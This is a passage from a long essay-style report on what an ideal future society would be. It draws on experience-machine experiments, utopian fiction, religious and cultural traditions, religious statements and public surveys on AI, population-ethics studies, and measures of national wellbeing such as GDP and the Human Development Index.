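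| Rowland, 2017 | 81 online workers | Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 online workers | Enter a machine and leave loved ones behind | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 online workers | The same, but loved ones have all entered machines | 32% |

De Brigard's results suggest that people are attached to whatever life they have, because half of his students turned down Monaco. He still holds this view, and adds in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) that people may also be avoiding risk. But his groups were small, and with 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only the 13% figure for his study and doesn't mention the prison, which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

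Weijers's study is more informative because he changed the scenario in steps, listed in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more. The last change was meant to reduce status quo bias, and asking about a stranger was partly meant to do the same, so that bias might explain between 12 and 24 of the 40 points. Much of the rest may come from people not accepting the scenario as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine broke the scenario's rules, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction.

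However, Boris would have had a far more enjoyable life in the machine, and people can care about reality but still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made both of Boris's possible lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Critics object that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, but he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

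A better objection to Rowland's test is that if choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, anyone with even a slight doubt about hedonism should choose it, just in case. So the result suggests that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but that weight could be small. When the machine offered Boris much more pleasure, only about half of Weijers's students thought reality was worth giving that up.

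Weijers's later experiment shows that people care a lot about relationships. The machine would have supplied improved versions of everyone they loved, but most still refused to enter. If their family and friends had already entered separate machines, 68% would enter one too, though they could never meet again. Weijers thinks these results weaken Nozick's argument. But a hedonist should think simulated friends are as good as real ones if they feel the same, and the 26-point change suggests that many people disagree. Some may just have felt guilty about leaving their families, even though Weijers told them to ignore that.

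### Why good worlds sound bad

Le Guin's narrator mentions the child only after asking whether we believe in the joyful city, and then asks whether its people are now "more credible". Many writers have had trouble making a good society appealing without adding something terrible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, showed several hundred people a range of utopias, some from books and some of his own. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5.

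Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, thinks descriptions of utopia tend to sound unappealing for three reasons. Stories need conflict, and so do many friendships and much of our humor, so a world without it sounds dull. A detailed description has to show people living in a particular way, and since no single way of life suits everyone, they seem to have no choice. Readers also compare the picture with their own lives, which contain many things they value but would never think to list. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thought each detail sounded like an improvement, but when he pictured the whole society, he imagined people with fake smiles.

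The description that did best in Karnofsky's survey gave little detail beyond everyone being rich, happy and free to do as they liked. That avoids the problem of detail, but it makes the society hard to picture and so not very inspiring. Karnofsky mentions the utopia in Banks's novels as one of the more successful, and notes that most of the action involves hostile civilizations outside it.

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a better future ought to shock us. Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since his time, but much of our world would still disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky tried to invent a good world that would offend him in the same way. In it, people keep scientific discoveries secret so that others can have the fun of working them out. Yudkowsky had always believed that science should be public, but he began to wonder whether the people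 in his story were right. He also warns that most shocking changes would be for the worse, so shock is not evidence that a change is good.

If both of them are right, a reader's dislike of an imagined society is very weak evidence that the society is bad. Suppose 80% of readers would dislike a detailed description of a truly good future, and 90% would dislike a description of a bad one. Someone who thinks a future is equally likely to be good or bad should lower the chance that it is good only from 50% to 47% after learning that a typical reader dislikes its description. Liking a description can mislead us too. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) points out that never having to work again sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but might be much less fun two months later.

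The reasons for a reader's reaction are more useful than the reaction itself. "I wouldn't want to live there" may only mean that the place is unfamiliar, whereas Morris's complaint about forced retirement at 45 points to a flaw that Bellamy could have fixed by letting people keep working.

### What an author can't prove

A reader can find a contradiction in a utopian ideal whatever its author was like, so Morris was too cautious in thinking that the only safe way to read a utopia was as an expression of its author's temperament. If a society claims to have no rulers but one man decides what gets published, as on Anarres, something is wrong with the claim. A single imagined case can also challenge a general theory. Someone who believes that contentment is all that matters has to accept *Brave New World*, provided its people are as content as Huxley says, or change the theory.

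But the challenge is only as reliable as our reaction to the case. The share of people who preferred a machine to reality went from 16% to 55% as Weijers changed the story, so a philosopher who had tried only one version could have drawn either conclusion, depending on the version. Agreement doesn't show that a reaction is correct either. Yudkowsky mentions that people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment, and few in the crowd would have said it was wrong.

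Fiction is weakest as evidence that a society would work. Bellamy could make everyone in his industrial army content just by writing that they were, and Morris could keep the shops full the same way. Readers of *Walden Two* tried to build a similar society in 1967, when they founded Twin Oaks, a commune in Virginia. They kept Skinner's system of labor credits but dropped much of the behavioral psychology that was supposed to make people cooperate.

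## How have religions and non-Western traditions pictured the ideal society?

Religions and old traditions have shaped what billions of people hope for. One of the shortest descriptions of an ideal society is in the *Li Yun*, a chapter of the Book of Rites, a Confucian classic compiled about two thousand years ago. In the chapter, Confucius leaves a ceremony sighing about the state of Lu and tells a disciple about an age he himself never saw.

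Confucius describes a past age he calls *datong*, the Great Unity, when people chose talented and virtuous men to govern. They loved other people's parents and children as well as their own. The able-bodied had work, and everyone looked after the old, the widowed, the orphaned and the sick. People hated to see goods wasted but didn't hoard them, and they left their outer doors open because there were no thieves. In the lesser age that followed, which he calls *xiaokang*, "small tranquility", families looked after their own, rulers left their states to their sons, and people needed rituals and city walls to keep order.

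Confucians have long disagreed about the passage. Some Song dynasty scholars doubted that Confucius said it, because it reminded them of Mozi, a rival philosopher who taught equal concern for everyone. Mencius, the most influential early Confucian after Confucius himself, had complained that Mozi's doctrine amounted to having no father. Modern politicians have adopted a more modest goal. In 2021, Xi Jinping announced that China had become a "moderately prosperous" (*xiaokang*) society.

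The reformer Kang Youwei moved the Great Unity into the future. His *Datong shu* ("Book of the Great Unity") appeared in full only in 1935, eight years after his death. In it he traces human suffering to nine boundaries, including those of nation, class, sex, family and species, and wants to abolish them all. In his ideal society, a world government owns the farms and factories, couples sign renewable contracts of up to a year, and public nurseries raise the children. Kang told his students that Bellamy's *Looking Backward* was a shadow of the Great Unity. But he also ranked people by color, and wanted to end racial division by making dark-skinned peoples disappear through resettlement and intermarriage with lighter ones.

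### Waiting for a ruler or for God

Al-Farabi, a Muslim philosopher of the tenth century, thought that a city is virtuous if its people help one another reach true happiness, which he identified with perfecting the intellect. He compared the virtuous city to a healthy body whose organs differ in rank and all serve the heart. Its ruler should be both a philosopher, who can prove what is true, and a prophet, who can put it into images that everyone understands. Different nations need different images, so virtuous cities can have different religions. He listed twelve qualities the ruler needs and admitted that hardly anyone has them all. Several people may rule together if they have the most important qualities between them, but a city whose rulers lack philosophy will eventually perish.

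Al-Farabi calls cities "ignorant" if they pursue goals such as wealth, pleasure or conquest. In one of these cities, everyone does as they please. He says it looks like the happiest of the ignorant cities and attracts all kinds of people, so both philosophers and every kind of vice can develop there. He would probably see Nozick's framework as a city of this kind.

Other Muslims objected to al-Farabi's whole approach. The theologian al-Ghazali accused him and his successor Avicenna of unbelief, partly for denying that God will raise people's bodies from the dead. The historian Ibn Khaldun remarked in the fourteenth century that the philosophers' ideal city was rare or remote and that they discussed it only as a hypothesis. Many Muslims expect justice to come from the Mahdi, a leader who will appear near the end of time.

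Jews and Christians share the prophet Isaiah's picture of a world where nations turn their swords into plowshares and the wolf lives beside the lamb. Maimonides, a Jewish philosopher who admired al-Farabi, read the wolf and the lamb as a metaphor. In his twelfth-century code of Jewish law, the messiah is a human king who restores Jewish independence, rebuilds the Temple and gathers the exiles. He doesn't have to perform miracles, but a king who fails at these tasks is not the messiah. Nature goes on as before, but famine, war and envy end, delicacies become as common as dust, and the whole world is occupied with knowing God. Maimonides insists that the sages longed for this age so they would have time to study, not so they could rule other nations or eat and drink.

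In the next century Nachmanides disagreed about the animals and expected predators to stop killing. Rabbis have more recently disagreed about whether people may hurry the redemption. Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine under British rule, saw Jewish settlement there as part of it. Joel Teitelbaum, who led the Satmar Hasidim, thought that founding a Jewish state before the messiah came was a grave sin.

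Christians have had the same argument about the kingdom of God, which Jesus said was near. The Book of Revelation describes a future without death or tears, preceded by a thousand years in which Christ reigns with his saints. Augustine, a North African bishop, once believed the thousand years would be an age of rest on earth. By the time he finished *The City of God* in the 420s, he had decided that they stood for the age of the Church, which had already begun. He thought that people who love God and people who love themselves would live mixed together until the last judgment, and that no government could separate them. He considered earthly peace worth having but believed it would never be complete.

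Augustine gives the example of a conscientious judge who can't see into witnesses' minds, so he has innocent people tortured to find out the truth. Some die or confess falsely. Augustine doesn't call the judge wicked, but says he should pray for God to deliver him from such duties. Augustine treated judicial torture as a permanent evil, but courts in many countries have since given it up. Judges still convict innocent people, though, and Augustine was right that good intentions don't prevent it.

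Many Christians have hoped for more than Augustine did. In 1534 radical Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster, abolished private property and proclaimed a new Jerusalem. A besieging army crushed them the next year. In *Christianity and the Social Crisis* (1907), the American pastor Walter Rauschenbusch argued that Christians should work for the kingdom of God by reforming wages and working conditions.

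### A golden age that doesn't last

One early Buddhist discourse, the *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, explains how a good society collapses. A king keeps order but neglects the custom of giving to the needy. Poverty spreads, and a man steals. The king gives the thief money to start a business, so others steal in the hope of getting the same. The king then starts beheading thieves, so other thieves arm themselves and kill their victims. As morals decline over many generations, human lifespans fall from 80,000 years to 10, and people spend a week hunting one another like animals.

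A few people hide in the forest, then come out and agree to stop killing. Their children live to 20, their grandchildren to 40, and as people give up more vices, lifespans climb back to 80,000 years. India is then so rich and crowded that a rooster could fly from one village to the next. A king rules without weapons, and Maitreya, the next Buddha, appears. But people still feel desire, go hungry and grow old, and the king gives up his palace to become a monk. Later Buddhists expected people to forget Maitreya's teaching, as they had forgotten the teachings of earlier Buddhas.

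Chinese rebels repeatedly announced that Maitreya, the future Buddha, had come or was about to. One of their uprisings, which began in 1351, helped bring down the Mongol dynasty. In the 1920s the Chinese monk Taixu urged Buddhists to build a "pure land in the human world" instead of hoping for rebirth in a distant paradise.

### Ideals for everyday life

The Andean ideal of *buen vivir*, "living well", is to live in harmony with other people and with the land. It draws on the Kichwa phrase *sumak kawsay* and has no golden age. Carlos Viteri Gualinga, a Kichwa thinker from Ecuador's Amazon, has written that his people have no idea of development as progress from a worse state to a better one. Ecuador's 2008 constitution made *buen vivir* a national aim. It lists rights to water, food and housing, among others, and gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to exist and to renew its cycles of life.

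The government then paid for schools and clinics partly with oil revenue. Alberto Acosta, who had presided over much of the drafting, became one of the government's critics. In 2023, 59% of voters voted to stop drilling in part of Yasuní, a rainforest park. Some scholars also think that activists and academics largely assembled *sumak kawsay* from older materials in the 1990s and 2000s. If so, it is poor evidence of what Andean peoples have always believed, though it may still be a good ideal.

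Ubuntu, from southern Africa, is usually explained with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999) that social harmony is the greatest good, and that resentment and even competitive success damage it. He chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which could grant amnesty to people who fully confessed to political crimes under apartheid. The family of Steve Biko, an activist whom police had beaten to death, wanted justice and went to court to stop the amnesties, but lost. A society that puts harmony first may leave victims without justice.

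African philosophers disagree about how much a person owes the group. Ifeanyi Menkiti held that individuals become full persons only through their community. Kwame Gyekye replied that individuals already have rights and a capacity to choose, which the community must respect. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in 2013 that ubuntu suits small, close-knit villages and that modern South Africa should stop trying to revive it.

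### Four questions

| | Who brings it about? | Where is the good? | Material abundance | End state, cycle or way of living? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Li Yun* | Able officials and a public-spirited people | Relationships | Enough for all, without hoarding | A lost age |
| Kang | A world government | Individuals free of suffering | Luxury from machines | A late stage of progress |
| Al-Farabi | A philosopher-ruler | The right order, which perfects minds | A means | An order that can decay |
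| Augustine | God | Love in the right order | Useful for now | An end state beyond history |
| Maimonides | A human king, as God promised | Knowledge of God | Plentiful, so people can study | A lasting age within history |
| Maitreya's time | People who reform, then a king and a Buddha | Release from craving | Vast but insufficient | Part of a cycle |
| *Buen vivir* | Communities, and lately the state | Relations with people and nature | Enough | A way of living |
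| Ubuntu | Everyone | Relationships | Something to share | A way of living |

No one in the table treats wealth as the purpose of a good society. Even Kang, who looks forward to flying ships, expects people to move on from comfort to the pursuit of immortality and then Buddhahood. This lends some support to Bostrom's worry about what people would have left to do in a "solved world", although several of these thinkers had an answer. Maimonides would have people study, and Maitreya would teach them to stop craving. Both activities would still be worthwhile if a machine could do them faster, because the good is in the person who learns or stops craving.

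### What religious leaders have said about AI

Recent religious statements on AI mostly set conditions for using it and say less about what society should become. In January 2025, two Vatican offices issued *Antiqua et Nova*, which treats intelligence as an essential part of how God made humans in his image. Its test for each use of AI is whether it promotes human dignity, people's vocation and the common good. A civilization of wise machines without any humans would presumably fail this test, however happy the machines were. The Vatican wants every level of society to respond, from families upward. The document also warns against "creating a substitute for God", as America Magazine reported.

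Pope Leo XIV followed in May 2026 with an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Two months later the Vatican hosted about 30 Nobel laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers, who produced a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the declaration as an outgrowth of the encyclical. In September Leo sent a message to a symposium in Rome that was due to end by founding a permanent association for AI and peace, according to Stanciuc's *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week* (2026).

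Islamic scholars began from a more permissive default. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI under six conditions, including that it have a lawful purpose, protect rights and be transparent. A secular regulator could accept most of the list, but probably not the condition that AI must not insult religions or their symbols. The academy also called for a study of whether AI could have legal personality, a question that matters a great deal for digital minds. Two months earlier, 53 countries had approved a separate charter, and ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) explains that existing charters "do not fully reflect Islamic values".

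Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, went further when he met the UN's deputy secretary-general in June 2026. According to the Bahraini newspaper *Akhbar Al-Khaleej*, he said that lasting human values are the ones revealed religions brought, and that no scientific progress can be a blessing without them. He asked who would control AI and by what values, and feared that a few people would decide everyone's fate. MacAskill shares that fear, but his proposal for open-ended reflection treats revelation as one view among many. In December the head of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said that AI tools are not an approved authority on religion, according to the newspaper *Al-Shorouk*. Anyone who agrees with him would be hard to win over to a society that let AI do most of its moral thinking.

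Buddhist leaders have tended to trace the problem with AI to the people who use it. Kuan Yun (2026), president of the Hong Kong Buddhist Association, said in a speech in Thailand that AI has no nature of its own and, like everything else, arises from causes and conditions. It magnifies delusion when driven by greed, but can help people understand the scriptures when guided by compassion. This view makes more sense for a tool than for a system that pursues aims its makers never intended. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, finds that Buddhists have mostly used AI and done little to shape it. The Buddhism & AI Initiative hopes to change that, and wants AI to benefit "all beings", a broader group than the humans at the center of the Vatican's statement.

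Jewish and Confucian views come mostly from individuals. Rabbi David Rosen, in Religions for Peace's *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026), urges religious leaders to help shape AI. No council speaks for Confucians, but one passage in the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, bears on machines that care for the old. Confucius complains that people call it filial to feed their parents, though they feed their dogs and horses too, and asks what the difference is without reverence. A robot could give every old person the security that the *Li Yun* describes and still not show them reverence. The Zimbabwean technologist Sabelo Mhlambi made a related argument from ubuntu in 2020, that AI designers go wrong when they think of a person as a separate, rational individual.

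### Agreement about hunger, disagreement about heaven

Nearly all these traditions hope for peace, an end to poverty, and care for people who can't support themselves. Religious leaders can act together on these shared hopes. *SGI issues statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2026) reports that Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organization, quoted Pope Leo's encyclical in calling for a ban on weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

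But the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of traditions suggests, because the traditions borrowed from one another. Al-Farabi drew on Plato, Maimonides on al-Farabi, and Kang on Buddhism and Bellamy. And as we saw earlier, agreement on things that are useful for almost any purpose is weak evidence that moral views will converge.

Ideals of caring for the weak did not always cover everyone. In the *Li Yun*, men have work and women have homes. Al-Farabi thought some people were like beasts by nature, and that cities could enslave the useful ones. Each author could describe a society that cared for all its members while not counting some beings as members. A rich civilization might treat digital minds the same way.

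Beyond peace and plenty, these traditions may disagree about whether a given society is a success. Kang's public nurseries would horrify most Confucians, who believe that people learn to care about others through family life. Al-Farabi would find common-sense utopia, with its many cultures and free choices, attractive but mistaken. Augustine would object to any society whose members believed they had already achieved the ideal. Someone committed to *buen vivir* might see settling distant galaxies as the accumulation they were trying to escape.

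Some of these ideals could coexist. One community could practice ubuntu while another prepared for Maitreya, as long as nobody stopped them. Kang's plan can't be limited to some communities, because it abolishes nations everywhere, and neither can an age in which the whole world is occupied with knowing God. Nature's rights are also hard to confine to one community, since a river or forest can't move away from neighbors who don't recognize its rights.

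## What do people say they want from the future?

Psychologists have only recently begun asking ordinary people to describe their ideal society. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2023) sampled people in Australia, China, the UK and the US, and found that most of them favored one of four kinds of society: Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist or Religious. All four kinds appeared across cultures, though the mix differed between countries. This is limited agreement, because a Religious society and a Futurist one may have little in common.

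### A green city and a rich one

In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked online workers to imagine living in one of two future cities. The green city runs on clean energy, looks after its plants and animals, and has "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". In the sci-fi city, everyone is wealthy and robots meet almost every need.

In a first study of 124 people, the green city scored 5.0 out of 7 and the sci-fi city 4.5, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a second study of 288, people clearly preferred the green city. Although neither description covered whether the residents were friendly, people expected the green city to be warmer, happier and more peaceful, and they expected less warmth in the sci-fi city than in their own ordinary lives. Common-sense utopia has both the abundance and the restored Earth, so we can't infer from these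 ratings what people would think of it.

Three earlier studies in *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) found that imagining an ideal society made people more willing to criticize their own society and try to change it, apparently because they compared the two. The more people liked the green city, the more they wanted to change society and the more likely they were to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity, but liking the sci-fi city was linked to neither. Fernando and colleagues think this is because ordinary people can help build a green city, whereas a sci-fi city depends on experts. However, those who liked the green city may have been environmentalists who would have donated anyway, and none of the four charities on offer promoted technology.

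Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues report in *Utopianism and Politics* that people at both ends of the US political spectrum think about ideal societies somewhat more than people in the center, while in Australia the habit is more common on the left.

In *Collective futures* (2013), Bain, Hornsey and colleagues asked 595 people to imagine the year 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana or a more powerful religious group. The participants predicted how society would differ in things like crime, inequality, technology and people's character. The only prediction that consistently went with supporting the change was that people would be warmer and more moral. These were expectations rather than hopes, and people's views of the change may have shaped their predictions, since someone who dislikes marijuana may expect its users to make society nastier. Still, the result fits the reactions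 to the two cities, as well as the *Li Yun* and ubuntu, which both put relationships ahead of wealth.

### Hopes for one's own life

There is plenty of data on what people want for themselves, and most want surprisingly little. *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) asked 2,392 people how much happiness, health, freedom, intelligence and so on they would choose if there were no limit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* gives the results. On average, people wanted to live to 90. If a pill kept them young forever, the median rose only to 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, and people put their ideal levels of most good things at about 70–80 on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (maximum). A second study in 27 countries found much the same.

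This supports Lukas Gloor's point that many people could have what they want without a galaxy. But someone can want a limited amount of happiness for themselves and still think that twice as many happy people would be twice as good. It is also hard to know what an answer of 100 means. If "maximum" happiness means feeling cheerful at a friend's funeral, someone who wants as much good as possible could still sensibly answer 75.

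In the largest study of hopes for AI, people also talked mainly about their own lives. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude sorted the answers by each person's main hope. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 19% wanted to do better work, 14% wanted personal growth or emotional wellbeing, 14% wanted help managing daily life, and 11% wanted more free time. Only 9% wanted AI to solve problems like disease, poverty or climate change.

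The words "for you" probably explain much of that last figure. Follow-up questions also changed people's answers. Many first talked about productivity, but when Claude asked what it would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families.

### Hopes for society

In late 2025, the polling company YouGov, working for Anthropic (2026), asked 51,993 Americans to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. This time, curing diseases came first (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Therapy and reducing loneliness came near the bottom, although some of the Claude users had hoped for that kind of support. The two studies asked different questions of different samples, so it is hard to say which difference matters more. Anthropic has an interest in the answers, but it published some unflattering ones, including that only 15% of the Americans trusted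 AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

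Americans would therefore probably not consent at present to handing the direction of civilization over to AI. But the poll asked what the government should do about today's AI, and someone who wants firm human control in 2026 could still be open to a different arrangement with systems that had earned people's trust.

A few surveys have asked directly about life once AI does most of the work. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, holds "Global Dialogues" in which people around the world answer questions online and vote on one another's answers. In the eighth round, 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two societies. The organization's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% preferred the one with guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and better conditions, and 39% preferred the one with a guaranteed income, where work is no longer central. People who chose jobs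 talked about purpose, identity and the company of others.

This result fits Morris's view, but the first society offered better jobs than most people have. Only 27% of participants said their current job met their own definition of a good job. Many might have chosen a guaranteed income over their current jobs.

The Dialogues also asked people what they expect, as distinct from what they want. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers more than 6,000 people, found that 53% expected AI to improve their community's wellbeing and 23% expected it to do harm. But 55% expected good jobs to become harder to find.

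### The distant future

There is much less data on the distant future. Bain and colleagues asked about 2050, and the AI surveys were mostly about the present or the next decade. The closest evidence comes from experiments on human extinction and population size.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. People ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order, from best to worst. Those people then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future. The table gives the share who agreed with him in different versions of the question.

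| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants would have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

In the first row, if the first difference is greater, then a future in which 80% of people die and humanity recovers must be worth less than half as much as a future without the catastrophe, on the scale that sets extinction at 0. That is hard to believe if humanity then flourishes for a million years and those later lives count as much as ours. Most people probably weren't thinking about those lives, since a short reminder doubled the share who agreed with Parfit.

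The last row shows that many people care a great deal about a good long-term future once someone describes it to them, but not whether their values are easygoing. A person who thinks common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can get would find its loss uniquely bad, and so would a person who thinks a billion galaxies of it would be a billion times better. Asking whether they would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a small chance of something vastly larger could tell them apart, but none of these experiments included that question.

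*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found in nine experiments with 5,776 people that people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This is evidence against most people sharing St Jules's view that adding happy people doesn't make the world better. But when Schubert and colleagues asked a sample of Americans whether a new happy person improves the world, the average answer was only 4.5 out of 7, where 4 was neutral.

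People also preferred populations with more total welfare and populations with higher average welfare, but these preferences can conflict. Suppose a world contains 1,000 people with a welfare of −100 each, and we add 1,000 more with −50 each. The average rises from −100 to −75, but the total falls because there is much more suffering. Participants tended to favor such additions, but they gave more weight to the total when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect.

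On average, people also gave more weight to suffering than to happiness. In a pilot study of 172 people, the median participant would create a world with ten people who generally suffer only if it also had at least 1,000 who are generally happy. That is a ratio of 100 to 1, far above the range of 4 to 10 that MacAskill tentatively suggests. The main study found a weaker asymmetry, and the answers may simply reflect a dislike of pressing a button that makes someone suffer.

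People seem easygoing about their own lives, but perhaps not about whole civilizations. If they care about total welfare, a small civilization may fall far short of what they would want on reflection, and if they give suffering a lot of weight, it could easily spoil a large one. The evidence is too thin for a firmer conclusion, because nobody in these experiments judged a civilization of anything like the size MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss.

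### How firmly do people hold these views?

Many answers depend on how the question is asked. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It is easy to call an issue the top priority without having to compare it with others. The AP-NORC poll has the same problem, because it let people call every goal very important.

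Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before it became the top priority. The median American in the first group said 30%, but put the actual chance at 5%. In a later experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk to a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. People apparently didn't base their priorities on these thresholds, and many may have made up a number on the spot.

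The Global Dialogues produced a similar puzzle. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% chose cash and 9% chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. That would make the two answers consistent, and it seems plausible because 56% distrusted their government.

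The samples are also unusual. Two-thirds of the people in that round were under 35, and all of them had reliable internet access. People who volunteer to talk to Claude about AI probably like AI more than most people do. The American surveys are more representative, but they leave out the roughly 96% of people who live elsewhere.

Experience might also change people's answers. Among the Americans in Anthropic's survey, 70% of those who didn't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Using AI may show people that their fears were exaggerated, but it may also be that less worried people were keener to use it, or that people stop objecting to whatever they have got used to, like Elster's fox. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years.

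People's views can also change after a few days of deliberation. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing policy in small groups, with balanced briefings and experts to question. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. If views on a familiar issue can change this much in a weekend, first answers about the far future deserve little confidence.

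In 2015, residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba met in groups to plan for 2060, and some groups had to speak as people living in that year. Those groups set different priorities from the others, and when the groups negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the measures came from those speaking for 2060. But the participants were still imagining what future people would want, and 45 years is short compared with the futures this report considers.

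In the Global Dialogues, people also vote on one another's reasons. The most popular reasons for guaranteed jobs and for a guaranteed income each won about 60% agreement. An undecided participant's statement that it was hard to balance financial security with the need to contribute something meaningful won 72%, so people agreed more about the problem than about either solution.

### What a majority can settle

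Surveys can show whether people would consent to a plan, and they can refute claims about what everyone wants. For example, the 52% who chose jobs count against the claim that humanity longs to stop working. Surveys can also reveal a flaw that a planner has missed, such as the coldness people expect in a city of robots.

But a 52% majority doesn't show that a society with guaranteed jobs would be better, even for the people who answered. The 39% who turned that society down would have to live in it, when a rich civilization could probably offer both kinds. Pollsters also can't interview most of those the choice would affect, such as farmed animals, digital minds that don't exist yet and everyone born after the survey.

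Majorities have also been badly wrong. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. If majority approval were enough to make a society good, the laws that banned such marriages would have been good in 1958.

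## How could anyone tell that a civilization is flourishing?

Governments mostly judge how a country is doing by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces. By that measure the United States did well in the third quarter of 2026, when output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But employees' pay and benefits made up only 49.6% of the country's income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

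Employees' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 104.4 while their share drops from 51% to 49.6%, their pay rises from 51 to about 51.8. Neither the falling share nor growth alone shows whether workers are better or worse off. GDP can also miss real gains. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report that the UN secretary-general commissioned from the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, points out that GDP captures free digital services poorly. If a free AI model replaces a paid consultation, the patient may get equally good advice while GDP falls.

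### Measures that go beyond output

The best-known alternative is the Human Development Index, which UNDP, the UN's development agency, has published since 1990. It combines scores for life expectancy, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example. Life expectancy there is 60.8 years. UNDP scores 20 years as 0 and 85 years as 1, so Benin's health score is (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. Its education score is 0.396 and its income score is 0.550. UNDP puts income on a logarithmic scale because an extra dollar does less for the rich. The index is the cube root of the product of the three scores, or 0.515 for Benin.

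Income above $75,000 per person doesn't raise a country's score on the Human Development Index, and nine countries had already passed that level in 2023. A society whose people lived to 85, earned $75,000 and spent enough years in school would get a perfect score, whatever the schools taught. A civilization spread across a galaxy couldn't score any higher, so the index resembles a very easygoing view of value.

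UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the world's score rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. It also introduced a Nature Relationship Index, on which the least and most developed groups of countries score almost the same, 0.62 and 0.61, although they have different strengths that the totals don't show.

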